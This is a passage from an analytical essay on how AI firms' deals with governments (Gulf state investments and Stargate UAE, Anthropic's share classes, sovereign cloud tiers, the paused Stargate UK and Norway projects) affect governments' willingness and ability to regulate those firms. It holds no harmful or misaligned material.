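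The profits mostly go to the firms and their shareholders, while the US government gets tax revenue, exports, foreign investment in American data centres and some influence. This division doesn't show that the firms are in charge, since companies in Farrell and Newman's theory also build hubs for profit before governments use them. A firm giving up income for the sake of American policy would be better evidence of Washington's control. OpenAI's delayed launch is a modest example. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for safety testing but complained about "the government picking the customers", according to The Jerusalem Post.

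When Anthropic and the government disagreed, the government won, though the company got its models back in under three weeks. There is also some evidence that Washington has acted on the industry's behalf. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who founded an initiative to promote European technology suppliers, says that American pressure led the European Commission to weaken its plans to favour them in public purchasing. Under the June 2026 proposal, only about 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard. Caffarra has a cause to promote, and the Commission may have had other reasons, such as cost.

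American support for the firms would change the earlier calculation about enforcement. In the first invented example, a government stood to gain $100 million by enforcing a rule at an expected cost of $80 million, so it went ahead. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that Washington would respond with tariffs or delayed chip licences that cost the country $1 billion. That raises the expected cost by $50 million to $130 million, so the government would not enforce the rule, even though the firm has made no threat. An exit clause in the contract with the firm would not reduce the added cost. But the partnership isn't responsible for all of that cost, since Washington can impose tariffs on a country that has no agreement with OpenAI.

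The risk of retaliation also depends on which firm a foreign government wants to restrain, and when. In mid-June 2026, a European regulator could probably have opened a case against Anthropic without much fear that Washington would defend the company. By November, Stan was reporting that the administration planned to name Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia as AI national champions, and the same case would have looked riskier. Foreign governments are least free to act when a firm and Washington want the same thing. When the two disagree, the US government can restrain the firm faster than any partner country could, but it decides when to do so and need not consult the countries that use the service.

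## What the Gulf states own in AI firms, and what the firms need from them

The claim that partner governments acquire a stake in AI firms is easiest to test in the Gulf, because the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar buy shares as well as services. The UAE has gone furthest, so if these deals turn any government into a stakeholder, they should have done so there. The country hosts a data centre for OpenAI, its state funds have bought shares in OpenAI and two rivals, and its officials have begun to use OpenAI's models to check permits.

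### Stargate UAE

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a plan for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described the campus as the largest such deployment outside the United States. Stargate UAE, which OpenAI announced a week later, is a one-gigawatt cluster inside that campus. It should cost about $30 billion, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

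G42 leads the project and its subsidiary Khazna is building the site, so the buildings belong to the Emirati side. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster, which will use Nvidia chips. An American operator could own many of those chips, because Washington's first export licences left out G42. OpenAI is the first customer, but Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and business to the most advanced models.

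Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who controls G42, is also the UAE's national security adviser, the president's brother and the chairman of MGX, the state-backed fund that invests in OpenAI. As argued earlier, a stake matters more when the same few people run the fund, the ministry and the regulator, and the UAE comes close to that.

The deal also sends Emirati money to America. OpenAI wrote of "dual investments", one in Abu Dhabi and one in Stargate's American sites, but did not give a figure for the second. According to a White House fact sheet from the same month, the UAE would invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. If a gigawatt costs the same in both countries, matching Stargate UAE would take roughly $30 billion, and matching the whole campus roughly $150 billion. This money buys a share in data centres, not in OpenAI, so the share's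 value depends on general demand for AI computing as well as on OpenAI's rent.

Construction has kept fairly close to schedule. OpenAI had promised the first 200 megawatts, a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4% of the campus, for 2026. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, by December 2026 Khazna had completed the two buildings that will hold this capacity, and the site was entering commissioning, when engineers test the power and cooling. In October 2025 Khazna's chief executive, Hassan Al Naqbi, expected to finish all five phases of the cluster within three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress*.

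At full capacity, the campus could also need electricity equal to up to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. A government that builds power stations on that scale for one industry has an interest in that industry's success even if it owns no shares in it.

### The agreements of November 2026

On 2 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met the crown prince of Abu Dhabi and signed four agreements (Stanciuc, 2026, *Altman signs four Abu Dhabi deals, from permits to Mubadala investments*).

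Under the first, the government is rewriting some of its policies and regulations in a form that AI systems can read. OpenAI's models then check applications for permits and certificates against the rules. A pilot on food imports is running at the Abu Dhabi Agriculture and Food Safety Authority. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision. The models run on chips inside the UAE.

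The second is with Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, and Inception42, a G42 subsidiary. They will use AI to analyse investments, find opportunities and assess risk. Mubadala bought shares in Anthropic in 2024 and helped to found MGX, so it may use OpenAI's models to assess investments in OpenAI and in Anthropic, its closest competitor.

Inception42 also agreed to spend five years bringing OpenAI's models to Emirati government bodies, businesses and schools, and to build products with OpenAI for large organisations. This gives Inception42, which the national security adviser controls, a commercial interest in sales of OpenAI's models. The fourth agreement is on energy. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, lists energy companies among the partners, and Altman predicted at the signing that AI would "transform the economics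 of the energy world".

None of the four involves buying OpenAI shares, but they increase the dependence and the number of Emirati organisations that would lose something in a quarrel. Before November, OpenAI was mainly a tenant and an investment for Abu Dhabi. It now also supplies officials who decide what food may enter the country, although only in a pilot so far.

### How much Gulf money OpenAI was seeking

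Lee also mentions reports that Gulf funds were discussing a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. That range is the size of the whole round, not the amount the Gulf would pay.

In talks that Bloomberg first reported on 5 October, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion, and several UAE funds, including MGX, were considering a joint investment of up to $10 billion, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI洽谈阿联酋资本参与300亿美元融资* (2026). The American asset manager BlackRock, the University of California's endowment and two venture capital firms were also in discussions. In late October, Wheatley's *OpenAI closing on $30B 'bridge' funding round* (2026) reported that the deal was nearly done.

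OpenAI valued itself at $1.4 trillion, excluding the new money, before it had a lead investor. Usually an investor proposes terms and the two sides negotiate. At OpenAI's valuation, $10 billion would provide a third of the round but buy only 0.7% of the company. Emirati money could therefore matter a good deal to whether OpenAI completes a round and still give the UAE a very small stake.

### What the Gulf funds hold

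The table below lists the main Gulf holdings in three frontier developers. Most of the amounts are missing because the firms usually announce who invested in a round but not how much each investor paid.

| Investor | Firm | Date | Amount | Share of the firm | Board seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGX (UAE) | OpenAI | October 2024, October 2025, March 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None announced |
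| MGX and other UAE funds | OpenAI | In talks, October 2026 | Up to $10bn | About 0.7% | None announced |
| Mubadala (UAE) | Anthropic | March 2024 | $500m | Just under 3% at the time | None announced |
| MGX (UAE) | Anthropic | February and May 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None announced |
| QIA (Qatar) | Anthropic | September 2025, February 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None announced |
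| MGX (UAE) | xAI | December 2024, January 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None announced |
| QIA (Qatar) | xAI | December 2024, January 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None announced |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI | Early 2026 | $3bn | About 1.3% at the time | None announced |

Mubadala's purchase is better documented because the seller was FTX, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, which had to report the sale to a court. If Mubadala has kept the shares, and later share issues halved its percentage to about 1.4%, the holding would be worth almost $20 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation that Anthropic sought in November 2026. That is 40 times what Mubadala paid. The UAE's largest stake in an AI developer might then be in Anthropic, which it does not host, rather than in OpenAI.

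Saudi Arabia invests mainly through Humain, which belongs to the state's Public Investment Fund (PIF). PIF also holds about 17% of Kingdom Holding, an early investor in xAI. Humain and xAI plan to build a 500-megawatt data centre in the kingdom and want to make Grok available across the country, which would make Humain xAI's landlord and distributor as well as its shareholder. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. Humain's xAI shares became roughly 0.25% of the combined company, which also launches rockets and sells satellite internet.

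Qatar, by contrast, has tied its AI shareholdings and its data centres to different companies. Its sovereign wealth fund, QIA, invested in Anthropic and xAI, while QAI, its national AI company, agreed with the Canadian asset manager Brookfield in December 2025 to put $20 billion into AI infrastructure. A dispute with Anthropic would therefore not directly threaten a Qatari data centre.

Other partner governments own shares too. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, co-led Anthropic's May 2026 funding round (GIC, 2026), and Temasek, the country's other state investor, also invested significantly. Five months later, Singapore signed its agreement to help evaluate the safety of Anthropic's models. The people who test the models don't manage the fund, and nobody has shown that the investment affected the agreement. But the same government now has reason to want Anthropic's models to be safe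 and to want buyers to believe they are.

### Votes

None of these funds could outvote the people who run the firms. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the company's directors, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX. Anthropic's arrangements are the easiest to examine because it had to disclose them when it listed on the stock exchange.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes several classes of shares. One Class F share, owned by a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the general vote. Ordinary Class A shares carry the rest. Class N shares, which mostly belong to strategic business partners, have the same claim on profits but no general vote. A separate trust, whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board.

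*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, according to the final prospectus, Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google owns 13.4%, all of it Class N. Because at least 28% of the stock therefore has no vote, a Gulf fund that owned 1% of Anthropic in Class A shares would have about 1.4% of the Class A shares and so about 0.7% of the general vote. The founders could ignore it, and even a majority of the general vote elects only three of the seven directors.

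But a shareholder can have influence without votes. Zinner points out that Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights over financing, deliveries and unpaid rent that their shares do not give them. A Gulf state that hosts a data centre could, as its landlord, have similar rights. A fund that might invest again can get a chief executive to listen without having a board seat.

### Are the stakes large enough to change a government's conduct?

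By itself, a shareholding of this size gives a rich government little reason to be lenient. If the UAE funds invested the full $10 billion in OpenAI and enforcing a rule lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, they would lose $100 million. That is less than 0.04% of the more than $300 billion that Mubadala alone managed at the end of 2024.

But under the enforcement rule described earlier, a government weighs that loss against what it would gain by acting, not against its total wealth. Even a rich government that counted only the money would drop a case worth less than $100 million to it. As before, though, only a far-reaching regulation, not a routine fine, is likely to cause a loss that big.

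The data centre could easily matter more than the shares. The first 200 megawatts should cost about $6 billion if they account for a fifth of the $30 billion. Suppose 70% of this pays for chips that lose their value over five years, as in the earlier invented campus. If OpenAI left and the site stood empty for a year, the chips would lose $840 million in value and earn nothing. With a 10% chance that enforcement drives OpenAI out, the expected loss is $84 million, close to the $100 million loss on the shares. For the full gigawatt, the expected loss is $420 million.

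These sums apply only if the Emirati side owns the chips and can't find another tenant. G42 loses only the rent on its buildings if an American company owns the chips, and nobody loses much if Microsoft moves in within a month. The UAE's financial stake in OpenAI therefore depends on leases that the partners have not published, perhaps more than on the shareholding that newspapers report.

The shares look even less important for Saudi Arabia and Qatar. If Humain's holding in SpaceX were still worth what it paid, a 1% fall in SpaceX's value would cost it around $30 million, whereas PIF manages over $900 billion. A Saudi official who hesitated to restrain xAI would more likely be thinking of the planned data centre or of Musk's standing in Washington.

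### Does owning several rivals cancel the loyalty?

MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It might seem to have no reason to protect any one of them, because customers who leave one firm will probably go to another in which MGX has a stake.

That reasoning works for a rule that hurts a single firm. Suppose a fund has $10 billion in each of two equally valuable developers (invented figures). A penalty lowers the first developer's value by 1%, and the second gains half of that lost value as customers switch to it. The fund loses $100 million on the first and gains $50 million on the second, for a net loss of $50 million. If the second developer gained as much value as the first lost, the fund would lose nothing.

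A rule that slows every frontier developer has the opposite effect. If it lowers both firms' value by 1%, the fund loses $200 million, four times as much, and no other holding offsets the loss. Such a rule might require developers to test dangerous models before release, or limit the largest training runs. Spreading money across rivals thus makes a government more neutral between firms but gives it a larger interest in the industry as a whole. MGX's portfolio should somewhat reassure people who mainly want fair competition, but not those who hope foreign governments will slow down frontier AI.

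The diversification also gives the investor more bargaining power. OpenAI and Anthropic both know that the next few billion dollars of Emirati money could go to Anthropic, so OpenAI can't count on getting it.

### Dario Amodei's memo

The deals might co-opt the firms rather than the governments. The best evidence is a July 2025 message to staff in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. Wired obtained and published parts of the message.

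Anthropic had been more cautious in 2024, when it reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers for FTX's shares in the company on national security grounds. In the memo, Amodei estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more of capital available, and thought that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it. He accepted that the investment would probably enrich dictators and was not happy about it. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle on which to run a business.

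He wanted Anthropic to seek purely financial investment from the Gulf while still opposing large training clusters there, because authoritarian governments could use control of the AI supply chain for military advantage or as leverage over democracies. But he recognised that the investment might not stay purely financial. Investors who could promise money in future rounds would have some soft power, and the largest sums might be hard to get without other concessions. He proposed finding out how much Anthropic could raise without such concessions, and refusing if the investors asked for them.

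The memo is unusually good evidence because Amodei wrote it for employees and admitted something that a company raising money would prefer not to say in public. He described how a government could acquire influence over a firm without any voting rights: the firm plans its spending around the government's next investment and becomes reluctant to refuse its requests. This is Hirschman's unspoken threat in the other direction, with the firm dependent on the government. The memo doesn't show that such influence worked, because Amodei was predicting the pressure and said he would resist it.

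An older investment shows what such pressure can look like. PIF invested $3.5 billion in Uber in 2016 and received a board seat. In 2019 Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told an interviewer that the Saudi government's killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi was a mistake, and compared it to a fatal accident with one of Uber's self-driving cars. He soon withdrew the remark. No one has shown that the fund asked him to make it, and he may simply have answered badly, but it seems unlikely that he would have made the same comparison about a government that owned no part of Uber.

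### Does Anthropic still need the money?

By the end of 2026 Anthropic was in a much stronger position than when Amodei wrote the memo. In November, when the company was seeking up to $64.4 billion, investors ordered about six times the shares on offer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026). The unfilled orders exceeded $300 billion, three times the Gulf capital in Amodei's estimate. Investors often ask for more shares than they want when they expect to receive only some of them, and Gulf funds may have placed some of the orders. Even so, Anthropic evidently did not need any single government's money.

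Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately. Zinner reports that the seven buyers were Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners, and that Anthropic estimated it would keep about $117 billion from the two sales together. No Gulf fund was among the private buyers. If Anthropic owes its investors favours, this sale increased what it owes its suppliers.

However, Anthropic plans to spend heavily. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure in the filing, and Zinner puts all the company's commitments at roughly $900 billion. About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year after September 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) counts $131 billion on hand before the listing. With the money from the listing, Anthropic has more than three times what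 it must pay in that first year. It could still need Gulf money later if revenue disappoints or stock market investors lose interest in AI.

The listing weakens the mechanism that worried Amodei. A private company has to persuade a few very rich investors to join each round, and one of them can hint that its next cheque depends on a favour, whereas a public company can sell shares to anyone. A Gulf fund can still threaten to sell its holding, but another investor will buy it at some price, and the company keeps the money it has already received.

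OpenAI is more exposed. It has postponed its own listing until at least 2027, so it still has to raise money privately, and the UAE funds were discussing a third of its latest round. But it raised $122 billion in March 2026, and Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*, stresses that OpenAI set the price at which it was asking for the $30 billion in October. A firm that depended heavily on one investor would probably have let that investor negotiate. Emirati money gives Abu Dhabi some influence over OpenAI, but that influence would amount to control only if OpenAI were in much worse financial trouble.

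### Power, tenants and customers

The Gulf also offers electricity and land. OpenAI originally planned ten gigawatts for Stargate in the United States. The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi equal 2% of that, and the full one-gigawatt cluster equals 10%. Losing the cluster would hurt OpenAI, but the company could carry on. This could change if local opposition or a shortage of grid connections delayed the American sites, because a finished gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would then be hard to replace.

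G42 has also tried to avoid depending on OpenAI. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported that in October 2025 G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm about joining the campus. Google and Microsoft could fill a lot of space, while the other three are mainly chip companies. Each additional tenant makes it easier for Abu Dhabi to enforce a rule against OpenAI, because the campus would still earn money if OpenAI left.

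Microsoft also has unusual influence over G42, a Gulf AI company. It invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. This is the only well-known investment between a Gulf AI company and an American technology firm that came with a board seat.

Abu Dhabi also hopes to sell AI abroad. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible Emirati export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. OpenAI claimed in its launch announcement that Stargate UAE could serve users within 2,000 miles, an area with up to half the world's population. If the UAE distributes OpenAI's models there, each side would need the other more, because OpenAI would reach customers through Emirati machines and the UAE would earn more when the models sold well. An Emirati regulator who restricted the models would reduce the country's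 exports, a much more visible loss than a small fall in the value of its shares.

But Xiao doesn't need OpenAI in particular for this plan. An exporter of AI services could offer several developers' models and drop one that behaved badly. The export business could tie the UAE to OpenAI or free it, depending on how many other models G42 is allowed to run, which Washington partly decides through its chip licences.

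### The war with Iran

The Gulf appealed to builders partly because of its reputation for safety, which suffered badly in 2026. Two of the three Amazon data centres that Iran damaged in March were in the UAE, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in a video that included a map of the site. The Straits Times reported that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war.

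Emirati officials have since been revising their plans for the campus. They will probably spread most of it over several locations instead of one ten-square-mile site, and are considering underground halls, air defences and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. The first phase should go ahead with some added protection. G42 said work was proceeding as planned, and Reuters could not determine how much the changes would cost.

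The attacks reduce what the UAE can demand from OpenAI. A data centre with missile interceptors and blast-resistant concrete costs more than one in Texas, and customers will want to know how long it would be out of service after a strike. To keep its tenants, the UAE may have to pay for the protection itself or accept a lower rent. It would then have invested more in keeping OpenAI, which would have less reason to stay.

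Before the war, one could argue that OpenAI needed Emirati land and electricity almost as much as the UAE needed OpenAI's models. That is now harder to argue, though OpenAI may still need Emirati money that much. In November, Altman praised Abu Dhabi's "bold, global standard for AI integration", but a chief executive would say much the same to an important investor as to an important customer.

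## How easily a partner government could switch supplier or be cut off

Most European partner governments use an American firm's services but own no stake in it. If their deals make them reluctant to restrain the firm, the most likely reason is that they fear losing the service. How bad the loss would be depends on what is cut off. A data centre keeps running if its chip supplier refuses to sell it more chips, but a chatbot stops within seconds if its maker blocks the account.

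### Chips, models, applications and staff

Nvidia can't recall chips it has delivered, but it can refuse further shipments, spare parts or software support, and Washington can block these by denying export licences. A government that was cut off would therefore feel the effects gradually, as its machines broke and newer ones outperformed them. Countries still waiting for their first chips are more exposed. Meinhardt and colleagues report that export controls on Nvidia's chips considerably delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

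Replacing the chips is harder if they came in one of Nvidia's AI factories, ready-made data centres whose parts fit each other much better than they fit a rival's. These can take as little as 90 days to install, which saves a country with few engineers a lot of time. A country that switches may also have to rewrite code. Code in a general framework such as PyTorch often needs only modest changes to run on AMD's chips, while code for CUDA, Nvidia's own programming system, needs far more. No European company makes a substitute for Nvidia's best chips, though the French company SiPearl designs processors for Europe.

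An AI factory protects a government against being cut off suddenly. CIO Dive, a trade publication, cites Nvidia's example of the French economy and finance ministry, which uses AI agents to process millions of documents. The agents are built on Nvidia's platform and run on infrastructure controlled in France. Nvidia probably couldn't switch them off remotely, but the ministry would need Nvidia again when the machines wore out.

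Models are the easiest part to cut off, as Anthropic's foreign users discovered in June 2026, and for many uses they are also the easiest to replace. A ministry whose software sends text to one of OpenAI's models can often send the same text to Claude or a Mistral model after changing a few lines of code. Checking that the new model works as well takes longer, and the ministry has to redo anything it adapted inside the old supplier's system, such as Estonia's version of ChatGPT for students.

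Most of the work goes into building the applications that connect a model to a ministry's records. A ministry can keep an application that it or a local contractor wrote and run it on another model. But if the same firm supplies both the application and the model, as with ChatGPT Edu, the ministry loses both when it switches supplier or is cut off.

People keep the skills they have learned if their government switches supplier or is cut off. OpenAI (2026) reports that more than 84,000 educators in Kazakhstan have completed its AI-readiness training, and someone who has learned to ask ChatGPT a clear question and check the answer can do the same with Claude. Governments risk losing more know-how when AI does routine work for years, as in the earlier example of the tax office, than when it does a one-off task. In Slovakia, for example, an education ministry team used OpenAI's agents to draft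 new professional standards for teachers. This cut months of work to hours, according to OpenAI, and the ministry would still have the standards if it lost access to the agents.

### Three tiers of sovereign cloud

The three largest Western cloud providers, Amazon's AWS, Microsoft and Google, are American companies that rent out computing and storage over a network. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities with a warrant or similar order can require an American company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored outside the US. Keeping records inside the country therefore doesn't by itself prevent the US government from obtaining them.

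Meinhardt and colleagues distinguish three tiers of sovereign cloud that these companies sell. The table's last two columns are inferences from how each tier works.

| Tier | Who runs the cloud | Exposure to an American demand for data | If the American firm has to stop supplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The American firm, with extra software controls | High, unless the customer holds the encryption keys | The service stops |
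| 2 | A local company, using the American firm's technology | Much lower | The service can continue for a while without updates |
| 3 | Cleared local staff, on machines disconnected from the firm's network | Lowest | The service continues until it needs updates or parts |

In the first tier, a customer of Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud can keep the encryption keys outside Microsoft's systems and revoke access at any time, leaving Microsoft with data it can't read. This protects secrecy but doesn't keep the service running. Microsoft and AWS have also promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues take such promises as an admission that American law still applies to these clouds. A court case could take months, and the ministry might have no service in the meantime. Anthropic obeyed the order it received in June before objecting to it.

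France has gone furthest with the second tier. The defence and technology group Thales owns most of S3NS, which runs on Google's technology, and French telecom and IT companies jointly own Bleu, which runs on Microsoft's. Both have sought SecNumCloud, France's strictest security qualification for clouds. American courts have much less power over Thales than over Google. But Google still writes the software, and if the US government banned it from supplying updates, unpatched security holes would accumulate in S3NS's system.

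AWS's European Sovereign Cloud is separate from its worldwide network, and only EU residents operate it. AWS owns it through German subsidiaries, so Meinhardt and colleagues judge that it gives less legal protection than a cloud owned by a local partner.

Disconnected clouds mostly serve armed forces, intelligence agencies and critical infrastructure. They offer the best protection against a remote shutdown, though Meinhardt and colleagues note doubts about how disconnected some of them really are. But they receive new models only when someone installs them. A government that wants each new model on the day it is released has to stay connected to the supplier, so it can be cut off by whoever controls the connection.

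### What the European deals commit governments to

Britain's agreement with OpenAI is among the loosest, and Britain could drop it at any time without penalty. According to OpenAI, the memorandum of understanding the two signed in July 2025 contains "non-binding commitments to explore" how the government could use advanced models and how Britain could get the data centres it wants.

Iceland has worked with OpenAI on the Icelandic language since 2023. It can't easily take back the data it contributed, but unless it promised OpenAI exclusivity, it can offer the same texts to a competitor. The partnership also hasn't tied Iceland to one supplier, since in November 2025 its education ministry and Anthropic announced a pilot that gives teachers access to Claude.

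Malta's offer of ChatGPT Plus reaches far more people, but government work depends on it less. If it ended, ministries would keep working, and a Maltese user could open an account with another chatbot the same afternoon, but would have to pay about $240 a year for something similar. Voters would lose the benefit, though, and a government facing an election might fear their annoyance more than a much costlier problem inside a ministry.

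Germany's version involves more companies. In September 2025 OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced OpenAI for Germany, a service for public-sector workers. It is meant to run on Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that uses Microsoft's technology. A German official who used it would rely on OpenAI for the model, SAP for the service and Microsoft for the underlying technology. The deal is between two companies, so a public body takes on an obligation only when it buys the service. If many public bodies bought it and connected it to their files, this could become the deepest of the European deals.

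The school deals are part of Education for Countries, which OpenAI launched in January with Estonia, Greece, Slovakia, Italy's conference of university rectors and four partners outside the EU (OpenAI, 2026). It combines ChatGPT Edu with teacher training, certificates and research on learning. Teachers usually get access first, and secondary-school pupils start with small pilots. Estonia is much further along, with more than 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers using ChatGPT Edu by May 2026. In Greece, OpenAI's most concrete result so far is the selection of 21 start-ups from 240 applicants for an accelerator.

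OpenAI's two announcements of the programme give no price or length for any country's contract. In Estonia, a study may tie the government to ChatGPT as much as the contract does. OpenAI, the University of Tartu and Stanford are tracking how AI affects the learning of 20,000 students over time, and changing the product partway through would spoil the comparison. But the study should also give Estonia much better evidence than most buyers have about whether to renew. OpenAI has promised to publish the findings.

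Singapore, which joined in May, has been trying AI tools from several suppliers in its schools. Schools can do this fairly easily because lessons don't depend on a connection to government databases such as tax records.

### Stargate UK

OpenAI announced Stargate UK on 16 September 2025 with Nvidia and Nscale, a British company that builds AI data centres. The announcement coincided with President Trump's state visit, and the British government included the project in a £31 billion package of technology investments. OpenAI's models were to run on British machines for work in which legal jurisdiction matters, such as critical public services, finance and national security. The main site would be Cobalt Park, near Newcastle.

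In *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025), OpenAI made a modest promise to "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in early 2026, with the potential to reach 31,000 over time. Offtake here means renting capacity that somebody else has built, and OpenAI promised only to explore doing so.

On 9 April 2026 OpenAI paused the project. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026), the company said it would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. Industrial electricity in Britain costs about four times as much as in the United States or Norway, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026). The complaint about regulation concerned copyright. The government had intended to exempt AI training from copyright, but musicians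 and other artists protested, and in late March it adopted a holding position without the exemption.

Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, told Parliament on 21 April that neither energy prices nor regulation had changed since the government announced the growth zone around Cobalt Park. He said the site's developers were talking to other possible tenants and that the programme did not depend on any single investor. In the same answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Zones* (2026), he said the government was helping builders with faster planning and grid connections and with targeted support on energy prices. A week later he added that investment decisions were a matter for private companies and that the government was still working with OpenAI, according to Parallel Parliament. He did not offer OpenAI anything on copyright in either answer.

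Narayan is right that OpenAI knew what British electricity cost when it made the announcement, so the price alone can't explain why it changed its mind seven months later. The retreat on copyright fits the timing better. But Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called the regulatory explanation "laughable", since the rest of Europe has similar copyright problems. In Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*, Bill McCluggage, a former deputy head of government IT, thought both stated concerns were real but unlikely to fully explain the pause. With a stock market listing ahead, OpenAI had reason to limit its risks, and pausing might also put pressure on the government to offer clearer support.

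If McCluggage is right about the pressure, the pause was a form of the threat that worries critics of the partnerships. It was a mild one because OpenAI was withholding something that did not yet exist, and British users of ChatGPT noticed no difference. Nobody had applied for planning permission or started building at Cobalt Park for the project, and The Next Web reports that, according to The Guardian, OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before the announcement.

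Nscale's other large British project has also struggled. In March 2026 a Guardian reporter visited the site of its planned supercomputer in Loughton, Essex, and found a working scaffolding yard. Microsoft was to be the main tenant but has pulled out, according to a Telegraph report cited in *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO* (Dina, 2026). *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (Patrizio, 2026) attributes the withdrawal to delays in getting electricity. A much smaller project with the telecom company BT, of up to 14 megawatts at three existing sites, is going ahead.

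The British government was slow to discover how weak such promises were. It had announced a contract with Nscale that nobody had signed, and its technology department admitted that it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments". If the government doesn't check whether a data centre exists, it is unlikely to know how much it would lose without it.

### Stargate Norway

The Norwegian project was more concrete. In July 2025 OpenAI, Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker announced a 230-megawatt data centre near Narvik, in the Arctic, which was to have 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Nscale and Aker would own it in equal shares. In *Introducing Stargate Norway*, OpenAI welcomed "the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", and Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* puts its planned share at about half the capacity. Norwegian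 start-ups and researchers would get priority access to some of the machines.

The digitalisation minister, Karianne Tung, laid the foundation stone in November 2025. At the same time, the local university, UiT, signed a cooperation agreement with the owners, its largest ever with a private company.

In April 2026, less than a week after the British pause, Nscale (2026) announced that Microsoft would take more than 30,000 additional chips at Narvik in 2027. Microsoft had already committed $6.2 billion to the site. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had held talks about capacity there but never reached an agreement. Perrigo's *Inside the AI Boom's Arctic Outpost* (2026), published in Time, cites a person familiar with the negotiations who said OpenAI had been slow to sign.

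OpenAI disputed that it had left. A spokesperson told ITPro, in *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*, that the company was "moving ahead with our plans in Norway" and would use computing there through Microsoft. This was cheaper because OpenAI's existing contracts with Microsoft already covered it. OpenAI may well end up running models in Narvik, but it has no direct obligation to the project that launched under its name.

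Nscale pays three to four cents per unit of electricity in Narvik, compared with a European average of ten. But OpenAI avoided a direct contract there too, which makes it more likely that it made both decisions because it wanted to spend less overall.

Perrigo found that OpenAI's departure hardly mattered to Nscale because demand for computing was so strong. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* estimated from satellite images and company disclosures that the site would have cost $3.5 billion by the end of the year, and identified Microsoft as the likely user.

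The Norwegian state owned none of the project, so it lost little beyond a famous tenant. Its policy did not depend on which American company moved in. The state treats data centres as critical national infrastructure and wants more of them. Builders need permits only from local authorities, and a bill to let the national government block data centres failed to win a majority in parliament. In *Data Centre*, a column for the regional newspaper High North News, Holm asks what has become of the "national control" ministers promised, now that Microsoft has replaced OpenAI and global investors own much of Nscale.

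Replacing the Narvik data centre's tenant would be easier than reclaiming its electricity. Other businesses in northern Norway have been told to expect no new power, Holm writes, while the site at its full intended size would use the equivalent of almost a third of the region's consumption. Analysts expect power prices there to double within two or three years, partly because of data centres. Norway has committed a scarce resource to the building for a long time, but several AI firms could use the building.

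OpenAI could leave first in both countries because it had signed so little. For the same reason, neither government had come to rely on its local computing. The lock-in that critics warn of might have happened if the projects had succeeded.

### What it would cost to switch

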